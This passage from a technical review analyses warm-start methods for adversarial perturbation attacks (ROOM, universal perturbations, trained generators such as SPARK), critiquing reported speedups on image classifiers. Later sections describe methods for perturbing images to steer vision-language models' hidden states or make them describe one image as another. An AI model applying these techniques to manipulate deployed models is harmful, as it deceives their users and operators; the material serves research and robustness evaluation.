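A perturbation can also be computed for each source class. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, without a target and directly from a network's weights. They removed the network's nonlinear parts, which left a single matrix with one row per class. The perturbation moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the source class's score relative to the average score of the other classes. This takes seconds and needs no training images, yet the perturbations changed 87% of labels on MNIST, 52% on CIFAR-10 and between 34% and 52% on five ImageNet networks.

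The rates varied widely between classes. On VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, the average was 46%, but 77 classes were below 20% and 37 were above 80%. Class-pair patterns may vary as much in usefulness. Guesmi and colleagues used four randomly chosen pairs out of the possible 90 in their time-limited MNIST experiments.

### How many steps a pattern saves

Guesmi and colleagues ran PGD for the same number of steps from zero, from random noise and from a ROOM pattern. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST (ε = 0.3, α = 8/255), a Wide ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-19 on ImageNet (both with ε = 0.03 and α = 2/255). The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates how many extra steps an attack from noise needs to match the ROOM result, assuming accuracy falls linearly between measurements. It is blank where the next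 measurement is too far away for that assumption to be reasonable.

| Dataset and steps | Zero | Noise | ROOM | Steps saved over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 76.3 | 4.6 |
| MNIST, 3 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 69.4 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, 5 | 96.8 | 89.5 | 47.7 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 10 | 84.9 | 47 | 13.7 | |
| MNIST, 40 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 71.66 | 62.1 | 48.81 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 40.87 | 32.28 | 26.53 | 0.3 |
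| CIFAR-10, 3 | 19 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 9.56 | 8.8 | 6.74 | |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| ImageNet, 1 | 75 | 71.87 | 55.62 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, 3 | 34.37 | 28.12 | 20.87 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, 5 | 15.62 | 12.5 | 8.37 | |
| ImageNet, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The attack that starts from the precomputed pattern stays ahead until no images are left to fool, with no sign of the crossover that the linear model predicts. The pattern saves a roughly constant number of steps on each dataset, as warm starts do for many solvers. It saves between four and five steps on MNIST, less than half a step on CIFAR-10, and less than one step on ImageNet.

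The steps on MNIST are smaller relative to the budget, which explains only part of this difference. The steps saved would move a coordinate by about half of ε on MNIST, a tenth of ε on CIFAR-10, and a fifth to a quarter of ε on ImageNet. One would expect this if the patterns follow shapes in the images, because handwritten digits are centered and resemble one another, while two photographs of a ship may have little in common pixel by pixel.

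The group describes ROOM as three times as powerful as noise after ten steps on MNIST. That figure is the ratio of the remaining accuracies, 47% with noise and 13.7% with ROOM. The success rates are 53% and 86.3%, a ratio of 1.6. The attack is targeted, but any wrong label counts as a success, so the table does not show how often the model predicted the intended class.

The ImageNet rows may also be based on very few images. All six nonzero accuracies for attacks started from zero or from noise are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a single batch of 32 images. If so, starting from noise beat starting from zero by one or two images. The ROOM accuracies are not multiples of 1/32, so they probably come from a different set of images or from an average over several runs.

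### A timed comparison with YOPO

The group also ran attacks under a time limit and compared ROOM with YOPO, a faster way of taking the steps. YOPO comes from *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) and relies on the perturbation entering a network only through its first layer. The gradient with respect to the input is a product of two parts, one for the first layer and one for all later layers. PGD recomputes both parts at every step. YOPO computes the second part once, holds it fixed for n small updates, and recomputes only the first-layer part, which takes little time. The YOPO-5-3 variant makes 15 updates with five full passes through the network.

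Zhang and colleagues designed YOPO for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, training a Wide ResNet-34 took 476 minutes with YOPO-5-3 and 2,713 minutes with ten-step PGD, and the two networks were about equally robust. Part of the speedup came from also using every full pass to update the network's weights, which does not help an attack on a finished network.

Guesmi and colleagues allowed each attack 40 milliseconds per image on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10. These were the accuracies under attack, in per cent:

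| Start | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, YOPO | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, YOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 51.2 | 44.6 | 30 | 19 |
| Noise | 17.6 | 16 | 21 | 17 |
| ROOM | 6.8 | 3.7 | 12 | 8 |

The budgets were 0.3 and 0.03, as before. Starting from the pattern instead of noise lowered accuracy by about 11 points on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10, while keeping the noise start and switching to YOPO lowered it by about 2 and 4. An attacker can use both, because the pattern changes the start and YOPO changes the steps, and the combination was the strongest attack at these budgets. With a smaller budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, adding YOPO to ROOM made the attack slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 16% instead of 15%.

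### The claimed frame rates

ROOM is best known for its speed. The paper's introduction reports that it is up to 12 times faster than PGD for the same success rate. The paper's abstract and Guesmi and colleagues' later abstract for the published version both give "up to 90" times. The experiments include two direct comparisons at a success rate of 60%, and neither matches those figures. On CIFAR-10, ROOM processed 200 frames per second and ordinary PGD processed 1.4, a factor of 143. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.025, the rates were 16 and 0.625, a factor of 26.

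The step counts point to much smaller factors. A success rate of 60% is an accuracy of 40%, and interpolating in the earlier table gives the number of steps that each start needs to reach it:

| | ROOM | Noise | Steps, noise ÷ ROOM | Claimed ratio of frame rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 143 |
| ImageNet | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 26 |

The ratio of steps relative to a start from zero is still only about 1.4 on both datasets. Loading a stored pattern does not make later steps faster, so a head start of less than one step cannot explain a hundredfold difference in speed.

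The timed comparison with YOPO contradicts the CIFAR-10 claim more directly. Ordinary PGD, with the same perturbation budget of 0.03 and 80 milliseconds per image (about 12 frames per second), reached success rates of 70% starting from zero and 79% starting from noise. The claim that PGD has to slow down to 1.4 frames per second to reach 60% can be true only if the two experiments used PGD in quite different ways.

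The MNIST results have a similar problem. Guesmi and colleagues report that at 1,250 frames per second, or 0.8 milliseconds per image, ROOM fooled the network on every image with a budget of 0.25, while ordinary PGD had no effect even with a budget of 0.4. In the comparison with YOPO, ROOM had fifty times as long and a larger budget, yet the network still classified 6.8% of images correctly. Some class pairs may be much easier to attack than others, which could explain the discrepancy, but the group does not suggest this.

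The timing method might explain part of the discrepancy on CIFAR-10. In 80 milliseconds, PGD from noise lowered accuracy to 21%. In the step table, that accuracy falls between two and three steps, so one step took roughly 30 milliseconds. At 200 frames per second, an attack has 5 milliseconds per frame, but ROOM checks the clock only before a step begins, so it would finish its first step however long that took. One step from the pattern gives a success rate of 51%, not far below 60%. PGD from noise would get past 60% with two steps, at about 17 frames per second. A rate of 1.4 frames per second would fit a PGD run that always completes 20 or more steps, even though most of the labels change much earlier, but this is a guess about the baseline.

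The 12-fold figure is easier to believe, at least for MNIST and a start from zero, where two steps from the pattern lowered accuracy more than ten steps from zero. The group's results are also more moderate for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which takes many iterations to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At the settings the group highlights, this attack took five times as long without the pattern on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10.

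For PGD, the step table is better evidence because it does not depend on the hardware or on how the timer worked. An attacker on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with time for two steps would raise their success rate by several percentage points by using the pattern, but their attack would not be an order of magnitude faster.

### What else could explain the gain

Even in the step table, part of the lead may come from the pattern's size rather than its direction. The stored perturbation comes from a finished attack and can use the full budget from the start. With a step of 8/255, an attack from zero on MNIST can use at most 21% of the budget after two steps and 52% after five. On CIFAR-10 it can use at most 26% after one step and 78% after three. An attacker who knew there was time for only two steps would choose larger ones, but Guesmi and colleagues did not tune the step size to the length of the run.

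The results are therefore more informative at the first step count where an attack from zero can use the whole budget. On CIFAR-10 that is four steps, and the pattern's lead has shrunk to about three points over zero and two over noise. On MNIST it is ten steps, and the lead is still 71 points over zero and 33 over noise. Size may explain much of the gain on CIFAR-10, but it hardly explains the gain on MNIST.

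A cleaner test would start from the same pattern with its signs flipped at random, which keeps the size of every coordinate but destroys the direction. Uniform noise is a poor substitute because its coordinates average only ε/2 in size. A pattern for a different class pair would also be a useful control, showing how much depends on choosing the right pair. The group's comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring patterns comes closest to such a test, and it suggests that direction matters a great deal.

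Choosing a pattern in ROOM also requires the image's true class, whereas an ordinary targeted attack requires only the target class. The attacker could find the true class by running the network on the clean image, but that takes time. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) estimates that 20 to 100 PGD steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, so one prediction takes about as much as half a step. The pattern saves less than half a step on CIFAR-10 but several steps on MNIST, where the extra prediction would easily be worthwhile. In a video, the attacker may already know the class from the previous frame.

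The accuracy of all three target networks fell to 0% or close to it within 40 steps, which shows that they were undefended. By contrast, the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still classified most images correctly after 100 steps at the same budget. Stored patterns may be much less useful against such a network. Gupta and colleagues collected single-step perturbations for MNIST test images and found the five directions that accounted for most of the variation among them. Random combinations of these directions changed 36% of the labels on an ordinary network and 1.7% on an adversarially trained one. On the ordinary network, 38 of the 81 class boundaries they examined were close to flat, while none were on the adversarially trained network.

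A flat boundary lets many images cross in the same direction, so this fits the idea that adversarial training removes what the perturbations have in common. But Gupta and colleagues pooled the perturbations from all the classes. ROOM would need only the perturbations for a single source and target class to resemble one another, and those could still do so on a defended network.

There is also some doubt about what the ROOM code does. The published pseudocode gives the update as

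x_adv ← Clip{x − ε·sign(∇J(x_adv, y_target))},

where x is the clean image and J is the loss. Ordinary PGD would step from x_adv, the current attacked image, by the smaller distance α. In the printed version, every step goes back to the clean image and moves by the full budget. The pattern would then affect the first gradient, but the first update would throw away the pattern itself. The pseudocode also sets x_adv to the pattern alone at the start, without adding the image, and never uses α.

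These are probably mistakes in the write-up, since the group adapted the attacks in Foolbox, a standard library, and the accuracies in the step table fall gradually, as they would with small steps. But anyone who implemented the attack from the pseudocode would be testing a different one.

### Later work on limited time and computation

Hou and colleagues also ask how to get the strongest attack from a fixed amount of computation, but they reduce the computation each step needs rather than change the starting point. They noticed that the activations each layer passes to the next soon change very little between PGD steps. In an undefended ResNet-18, the input to one of the last layers changed by 47% at the first comparison and by 12% three steps later. In the first layer, the change was only about 1% from the beginning.

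To reduce computation, the Spiking-PGD attack compares each layer's input with its input at the previous step before computing the layer. If the relative change is below a threshold ρ, it reuses the old output. Automatic differentiation would then return a gradient of zero because the reused output doesn't depend on the new input, so the attack takes the gradient at the stored output and manually passes it back through the layer's weights. A higher ρ skips more layers but makes the attack somewhat weaker.

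On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Spiking-PGD reduced accuracy more than PGD did at every level of computation the group tested, and its advantage was largest at the lowest levels. They measured computation as the share of full-precision operations performed, not as running time, so the results do not show how many more frames per second an attacker could process. They did not compare the method with ROOM or try starting it from stored perturbations.

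An attacker could combine the two methods, but they may suit different targets. Activations changed less between steps on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one, which should let Spiking-PGD reuse more of them. Class patterns are likely to be weaker against adversarially trained networks, judging by the results of Gupta and colleagues.

Some recent evaluations set time limits but don't use stored starts. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) searches for small rotations that disrupt a system for estimating an object's position and orientation. It gives each attack between 0.1 and 5 seconds per image and plots the success rate and median error against time. The attacks Auto-PGD and GeoRobust both degraded the system's accuracy, but at different speeds. ROOM's frame rates would have been much easier to check from full curves like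 these than from a few selected points.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) includes both parts of ROOM but doesn't combine them. Its offline attack on a surgical robot's control network computes a perturbation from recorded data and applies it to many observations. Its online attack uses PGD to compute a new perturbation for each observation while the robot is moving. Starting each online run from the offline perturbation would make this a ROOM-style attack.

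## Starting from a universal perturbation

An attacker who uses ROOM must know an image's true class and store a pattern for each pair of classes. With a universal perturbation, they can store one pattern and start every attack from it. That pattern has to work on images of every class, so it helps only if the perturbations that fool a network on different images have something in common.

### Why one direction works on many images

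Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for this common part in the network's decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the predicted label changes. The shortest perturbation r(x) that changes the label of an image x meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows the boundary's orientation near that image. If a network were linear and had only two labels, the boundary would be flat and r(x) would lie along the same line for every image.

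To see how close a real network comes to this, the group computed r(x) for many images on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They scaled each r(x) to length 1 and computed the singular values of the matrix with these vectors as columns, which show how many directions are needed to describe them. The singular values fell quickly compared with those for random vectors, so relatively few directions account for most of the variation in the boundary's orientation near natural images.

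The group then compared perturbations with a Euclidean length of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. A random vector changed 10% of the labels. A random mixture of the first 100 singular directions changed 38%, on images not used to find those directions. A universal perturbation changed 85%.

A network can have more than one universal perturbation. The group computed five for GoogLeNet by going through the images in different orders, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Images therefore share a set of useful directions, and a universal perturbation is one of them.

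But a universal perturbation can change most labels without agreeing closely with each image's own gradient. The group estimates that a random perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image, which by their formula makes the shortest successful perturbation about 52 long. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation of length 2,000 crosses it as long as its cosine similarity with r(x) is at least 0.026. If the coordinates are of equal size, that corresponds to a sign agreement p of only 0.513. Real universal perturbations may be much better aligned, but a high success rate doesn't prove that they are. In the linear model, a full-size start needs p above about 0.57 to stay ahead of a cold start for even one step of ε/4.

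Given these same numbers, starting from a universal perturbation will probably save few steps on an undefended classifier. One PGD step of size 1 on the 0-to-255 scale has a length of nearly 400 and follows the image's own gradient, so it will usually go well past a boundary 52 away. A universal start could save more when the attack is harder, as with a defended network or a target label that is hard to reach. But universal perturbations are poorly suited to many target labels, because they push most images into a few dominant ones.

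Researchers disagree about why the boundaries line up. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) favours an older hypothesis that networks behave much like linear classifiers, so adversarial perturbations align with the network's weights regardless of the image. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes later work in which consistently curved boundaries explained universal perturbations better than flat ones. If the boundaries are curved, a warm start along the shared direction would also change the gradient that PGD follows next.

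### Computing the perturbation and refining it

The original algorithm solves a small optimisation problem for each image in turn. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced this with ordinary gradient steps on the average loss. If the steps use the sign of the gradient, the update is almost the same as in PGD:

v ← Π[v + α·sign(average of ∇L(x + v, y) over a batch of images x)]

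Each step uses a new batch from the training set, and v carries over from one batch to the next. The averaged gradient has the sign that suits the batch as a whole, with more weight on images that have large gradients. To refine v for a new image, the attacker sets δ(0) = v and runs PGD on that image alone, which corrects the coordinates where the image needs the opposite sign.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack could raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong about a few images while it still classifies the rest correctly. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) uses a cap of about 1.6, so an image stops contributing to the gradient once the probability of its correct label falls below 0.2.

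On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale), Shafahi and colleagues lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 13.8% with sign steps, but only to 42.6% with plain gradient steps. On ImageNet, their method was 13 times as fast as the original algorithm.

Preparing a stronger perturbation takes longer. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacking the ImageNet network VGG-16 took 28 minutes with the basic stochastic method and 2 hours 21 minutes with the paper's own method, DM-UAP. Before each update to the perturbation, DM-UAP slightly adjusts the network's weights and the training images to make the images harder to misclassify. Its perturbation changed an average of 69.8% of labels across five networks, compared with 60.9% for the basic method.

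The number of training images can matter even more. On ResNet-152, the basic method changed 90% of labels when trained on 10,000 images and 19% when trained on 500. With 500 images, DM-UAP changed 84%. An attacker with few images could easily end up with a starting perturbation that works well only on those images.

Even the best universal perturbation can't do everything that PGD does. When Mummadi and colleagues attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, perturbations made for one image added traces of the target scene and also weakened edges in the original. A universal perturbation can't weaken those edges because it doesn't depend on where they are, so it has to add stronger traces of the target. PGD still has to erase what is already in the image during refinement.

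### Training the start for one step of refinement

The stochastic method looks for a perturbation that works without refinement, but a warm start needs to work well after refinement. Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021) trained for this in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*. In each round, they take a gradient step from the current starting perturbation on one batch, measure the loss on another batch after that step, and change the starting perturbation to raise that loss.

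They tested the trained starts on seven ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, using only 100 images to compute each start. One full-size gradient step (FGSM) reduced average accuracy to 37.5% from a zero start and to 21.5% from the trained start. Ordinary universal perturbations without refinement reduced it to 50.8%.

Under the linear model, no stored start can beat a full-size step from zero, so the model doesn't predict this gain. Curvature could explain it, since a random first step also strengthened FGSM by about 8 points on the ordinary networks of Mądry and colleagues. The gain could also come from a larger budget. The published algorithm clips the start but shows no clipping after the refinement step, so the final perturbation could reach 16/255, twice the budget FGSM had.

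The results also suggest that the exact direction of the starting perturbation was not very important. On ResNet18, perturbations trained on the other six networks left accuracies of 21.3% to 24.9%, close to the 20.3% from its own perturbation and far below the 41.4% when starting from zero. On VGG19, five of the six perturbations from other networks worked better than its own. Yuan and colleagues did not try random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the gain needs a trained start. They also did not start from an ordinary universal perturbation, so the benefit of the special training is unclear.

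*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) warm-starts the offline phase. Its attack on models that take both images and text needs a new universal perturbation for every target, so it first learns a common starting point from many targets. A few steps from there on a handful of images should produce a strong perturbation for a new target.

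### PrivMark's nearly universal start

*PrivMark* uses a warm start in a much longer attack. It perturbs photographs so that vision-language models leave a person's age, gender, race, eye colour and weight out of their descriptions and refuse to answer direct questions about these attributes.

The loss depends on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. For each of the two behaviours, the researchers computed a steering vector, which is the average difference in hidden states between responses that protect privacy and responses that don't. PGD then changes the pixels to shift the hidden states in the direction of this vector, with cosine similarity as the main measure of success.

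The attack starts from a universal perturbation, scaled by a learned factor, plus the output of a small network that takes the image as input. It then runs for 100 steps with a budget of ε = 26/255. The momentum is 0.95, so older gradients lose weight only gradually, and the step size falls from 0.08ε to 0.008ε. Each image takes 12 to 15 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters.

With a zero start, the rates at which the method suppresses attributes and induces refusals drop by 4 to 8 percentage points. On LLaVA-1.5, one of the three models, the full method's rates were 59.8% and 72.7%, respectively. The choice of start did not measurably change the rest of the descriptions or the answers to unrelated questions.

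The size of the starting perturbation doesn't readily explain this gain. Its average Euclidean length was 6.26, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so a perturbation with every coordinate at ±26/255 would have a length of 39.6. The starting perturbation is about 16% as long, and an attack from zero can cover the same distance in its first two steps.

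A cold start can also reach any point in the budget. The 100 step sizes add up to about 4.4ε, and crossing the whole budget from −ε to +ε takes only 2ε, so a coordinate that starts at zero could get to either edge and back before the run ends.

The remaining possible explanation is the direction of the starts. Starts for different images had a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.952, and 93.6% of their energy (squared length) lay along one shared direction. The image-specific part was therefore only about a quarter as long as a typical start. A good shared direction could put the attack on a better path early on, when the steps are largest and momentum preserves the influence of the first gradients, whose weight takes 13 or 14 steps to halve.

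Based on these figures, *PrivMark* recommends using the universal perturbation alone, but does not test it that way. It would probably work about as well, though the energy figure doesn't prove it. The small network could add nearly the same pattern to every image, which would make the shared direction differ from the universal perturbation. The remaining 6.4% of the energy could also have a disproportionate effect if it falls on the right pixels. Starting every image from the average of the generated starts would test the second possibility, and starting from the universal perturbation alone would test both at once.

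Zero initialization is also an awkward control for this loss, because an unperturbed image doesn't shift the hidden states, and the cosine similarity between a zero shift and a steering vector is undefined. Code usually avoids the division by zero by adding a tiny constant, which should still give a usable first gradient, but small random noise would be a safer control. An appendix to *PrivMark* mentions a "zero/random initialization" but doesn't give separate results for the two.

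Some of the gap could be chance. When the researchers repeated the whole process seven times, retraining the generator each time, the standard deviation of the suppression and refusal rates ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points, depending on the model and the measure. A gain of 8 points is large compared with that variation, but a gain of 4 points on one of the noisier measures could be mostly luck if it comes from a single run.

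It is also unclear how many steps the warm start saves. Suppression kept rising up to 500 steps, the most the researchers tried, so the attack had not converged after 100. The refusal rate peaked at around 200 steps and then fell. All these runs used the warm start. If a zero start caught up after 120 steps, the universal perturbation would save a few seconds per image. If it never caught up, the universal perturbation would improve the final result.

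### When the shared part is too weak

A universal perturbation can fail to change labels because it points in a poor direction or because it is too small. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove lower bounds on the success rate that depend on how well the perturbation aligns with the model's gradients and on the margin, which is roughly the distance to the decision boundary. A warm start needs only the alignment, since PGD can cover the remaining distance. A low success rate is therefore a bad sign for a warm start only if an attack on individual images does much better with the same budget.

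Shafahi and colleagues measured the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under universal perturbations with a budget of 8:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under a universal perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| Against FGSM | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| Against PGD | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| Against a universal perturbation | 93.5 | 91.8 |

The universal perturbation lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by about one percentage point. With the same budget and a single gradient step from zero, Mądry and colleagues lowered the accuracy of two PGD-trained networks to 51.7% and 56.1%. Distance alone can't explain the difference, so the direction must be poor. If accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the gain in the linear model, the universal perturbation achieves about 4% of what one step does, which puts p at about 0.52. A full-size start of that quality would lose its advantage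 within the first step. This is a crude estimate, but p would have to be much higher for the start to be useful.

Weaker defences leave more of the shared part intact. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ImageNet network further on images with one of ten stored universal perturbations added. A newly computed perturbation still changed the network's label on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the extra training, and repeating the procedure did not lower the rate further. The FGSM-trained network in the table is an intermediate case, where starting from a universal perturbation might still save a step.

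The results are different for street scenes. Mummadi and colleagues looked for the smallest budget at which an attack makes the network label at least 95% of pixels as if they belonged to one fixed target scene. They compared standard adversarial training with their own variant, shared adversarial training, which computes one perturbation for a group of training images instead of one for each. The budgets below are the smallest they found, so a better attack might need less. The 2.8 follows from their statement that standard adversarial training raised the per-image budget fourfold.

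| Training | Budget for one image | Budget for all images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2.8 | 19.9 | 7 |
| Standard adversarial | 11 | 62.5 | 6 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 | 19 |

Standard adversarial training made the universal and single-image attacks harder by similar factors, so the shared part of the perturbation lost little of its relative strength. This may be because the target is fixed, so every image has to acquire the same roads and buildings in the same places. A universal start could still help an attack like this one on a defended network. It would probably help much less after shared adversarial training, where an attack on one image succeeds with about a twentieth of the budget that the universal attack needs.

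These experiments test universal perturbations as complete attacks. None of the three groups refined them with PGD on the defended networks, and Yuan and colleagues left robust models to future work. Training methods such as FGSM-UAP start single-step attacks from a universal perturbation, but the network they attack is still being trained.

### Perturbations from a different architecture

A universal perturbation tends to be weaker on networks it was not computed for. With a budget of 10/255, Zhang and colleagues' perturbations changed 93% to 98% of labels on the networks they were computed for. On other convolutional networks, they changed between 39% (computed on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-152) and 96% (between the closely related VGG-19 and VGG-16). Perturbations computed on four vision transformers, which have a different design, changed an average of 40% to 55% of labels on the five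 convolutional networks.

Such rates are hard to compare between papers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in 2016 that a perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed 58% of labels on ResNet-152. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same method with the same budget, they got 30%.

Perturbations can also transfer better in one direction between architectures than in the other. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, studied image encoders trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with their captions; many vision-language models use these encoders. Perturbations from convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers, while those from transformers transferred well to convolutional encoders. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), a perturbation computed only on GoogLeNet cut accuracy more on ResNet-50 (by 45.2%) than on GoogLeNet itself (29.2%),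 and cut it by 22.9% on the transformer ViT-B/16.

Using more source models helps considerably. With a budget of 12/255, a perturbation from one encoder reduced the accuracy of nine unseen encoders by an average of 48.4% relative to their clean accuracy. With a pool of 64 encoders, the reduction was 75.6%. At each step, the attack used only the 16 encoders that seemed hardest to fool or that it had rarely used. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of these perturbations, which other researchers could use as starting points without doing any offline computation.

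A perturbation computed for another network may add little once the attacker can optimise on the target itself. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) computed universal perturbations for three larger ImageNet networks, starting either from random noise or from the finished perturbation of a smaller network. Starting from the smaller network's perturbation instead of noise raised the share of predicted labels that changed by only 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points, to between 46% and 59%.

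## Starting points produced by a trained generator

A trained generator computes a separate starting perturbation for each input in a few forward passes, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for every image. PGD then refines the generator's output.

### Spreading the cost over many attacks

This approach is usually called amortized optimization because, as Amos explains in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), it spreads the computation over many similar problems. A network learns to predict the solution from a description of the problem. In one of Amos's examples, a network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

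An attack generator takes an image, perhaps with a target, and predicts a perturbation. Amos notes that networks that predict solutions to optimization problems tend to work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A perturbation for a typical photograph has about 150,000, so the predictions will probably be rough and worth refining.

An attacker can train the network by regression, running many complete attacks and teaching the network to reproduce the resulting perturbations. Amos warns that this can fail when a problem has several solutions. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks do have several, and a network trained to match all of them may output something like their average. Alternatively, the attacker can apply the attack's own loss to the network's output and adjust the weights to improve it, so that any good perturbation counts as a success.

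The attacker must also decide whether to train the generator for outputs that already work well or for outputs that work well after some PGD steps. Yuan and colleagues trained their universal start to work well after one step. With most solvers, training through later steps requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. PGD is easier because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so a small change in the start usually passes through a step unchanged unless clipping removes it. However, training still has to run all the steps.

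Researchers have also tried generated starts in other settings. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) uses a generator to turn an image and the signs of its gradient into a start for adversarial training. The generator in *PrivMark* came to produce nearly the same pattern for every image. Storing solved problems is simpler than training a network. *Memory-Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (2026) studies how stored solutions can replace online iterations and proves matching upper and lower bounds for convex problems.

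### How SPARK makes a perturbation

SPARK, a generator built by Shahgir and colleagues, produces starting points for attacks on vision-language models. The attacker has a source image and a target image, and wants the model to describe the source as if it showed the target. A website owner might do this to stop automated scraping.

The attacker can't compute gradients on the victim model, so they use surrogate encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers representing its content. The attacker changes the source image until its numbers resemble those of the target image, and hopes that the victim model will also process the changed image as if it were the target.

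SPARK takes as input the source image, the target's representations from three surrogate encoders, the current perturbation and the number of the current pass. It begins with uniform noise and runs the same network, G, four times. Each pass outputs a correction:

h(k+1) = h(k) + G(x, z, tanh h(k), k)

δ(k+1) = ε·tanh h(k+1)

Here x is the source image, z contains the target's representations, and k is the pass number. The state h has one number, of any size, for each coordinate of the perturbation. The tanh function squeezes these numbers into the range from −1 to 1, so δ stays within the budget without clipping. With ε = 16/255, a coordinate with h = 0.5 has a perturbation of 7.4/255. A correction of +1 to h raises the perturbation to 14.5/255, and another +1 raises it only to 15.8/255.

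SPARK bounds its output with tanh, which helps training because the gradient becomes small near the edge but doesn't vanish. If SPARK clipped its output instead, any coordinate beyond the edge would have a gradient of zero, and training could not correct it.

The training loss comes from PRAFAttack, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. The loss compares the encoders' final representations of the perturbed source and the target, and also their representations from selected intermediate layers. For the intermediate layers, it uses only the 60% of image patches that match best, because the two images have different layouts and many of their patches are unrelated.

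Shahgir and colleagues apply this loss to a random crop of the image after each pass and average the losses, so every pass has to produce a usable perturbation. They keep the encoders fixed and train only the generator's 9.8 million weights.

The repeated passes help a lot. Without PGD refinement, a generator trained for one pass succeeded on 42.2% of image pairs, and one trained for four passes succeeded on 53.4%. A wider single-pass network that used about as much computation as the four-pass generator reached only 43.7%. Applying the loss after every pass matters less, since a version trained only on its final output still reached 52.2%.

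Giving each pass its own weights quadrupled the network's size and lowered its training and validation losses, but its success rate fell to 50.8%. The group suspects that the larger network overfitted to the surrogate encoders. A perturbation can therefore do better on the attack's own loss but work less well on the victim models.

### Replacing the noise in three attacks

To use SPARK as a warm start, the group replaced the random noise at the beginning of an existing attack with SPARK's output and left everything else unchanged. They tried this with three attacks:

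- PRAFAttack, which uses the same loss as SPARK's training.
- MPCAttack, from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. Its loss moves the image's representation towards the target and away from the original source.
- M-Attack-V2, from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. It averages the gradients from several crops of the source and uses extra images similar to the target.

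Of the three attacks, only MPCAttack starts from noise as originally described. The published algorithms for PRAFAttack and M-Attack-V2 start from the clean image, but this probably makes little difference in a long run. PRAFAttack uses a budget of 16/255 and steps of 1/255, so a coordinate can move from one end of the allowed range to the other in 32 steps, and the main comparison runs for 300 steps.

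SPARK's training data was 50,400 image pairs from 800 ImageNet classes. Each of the three test sets had 1,000 pairs. The first contained new images from the same 800 classes, the second contained images from 200 classes held out of training, and the third came from ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs.

The victims were six open vision-language models. Each model described the attacked image and the target image in one short sentence. Another language model, the judge, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives average success rates over the six models, in per cent:

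| Attack and start | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone, no PGD steps | 53.4 | 40.8 | 19.9 |
| PRAFAttack from noise | 61.6 | 58.8 | 43.0 |
| PRAFAttack from SPARK | 69.0 | 66.6 | 52.0 |
| MPCAttack from noise | 48.5 | 44.7 | 31.6 |
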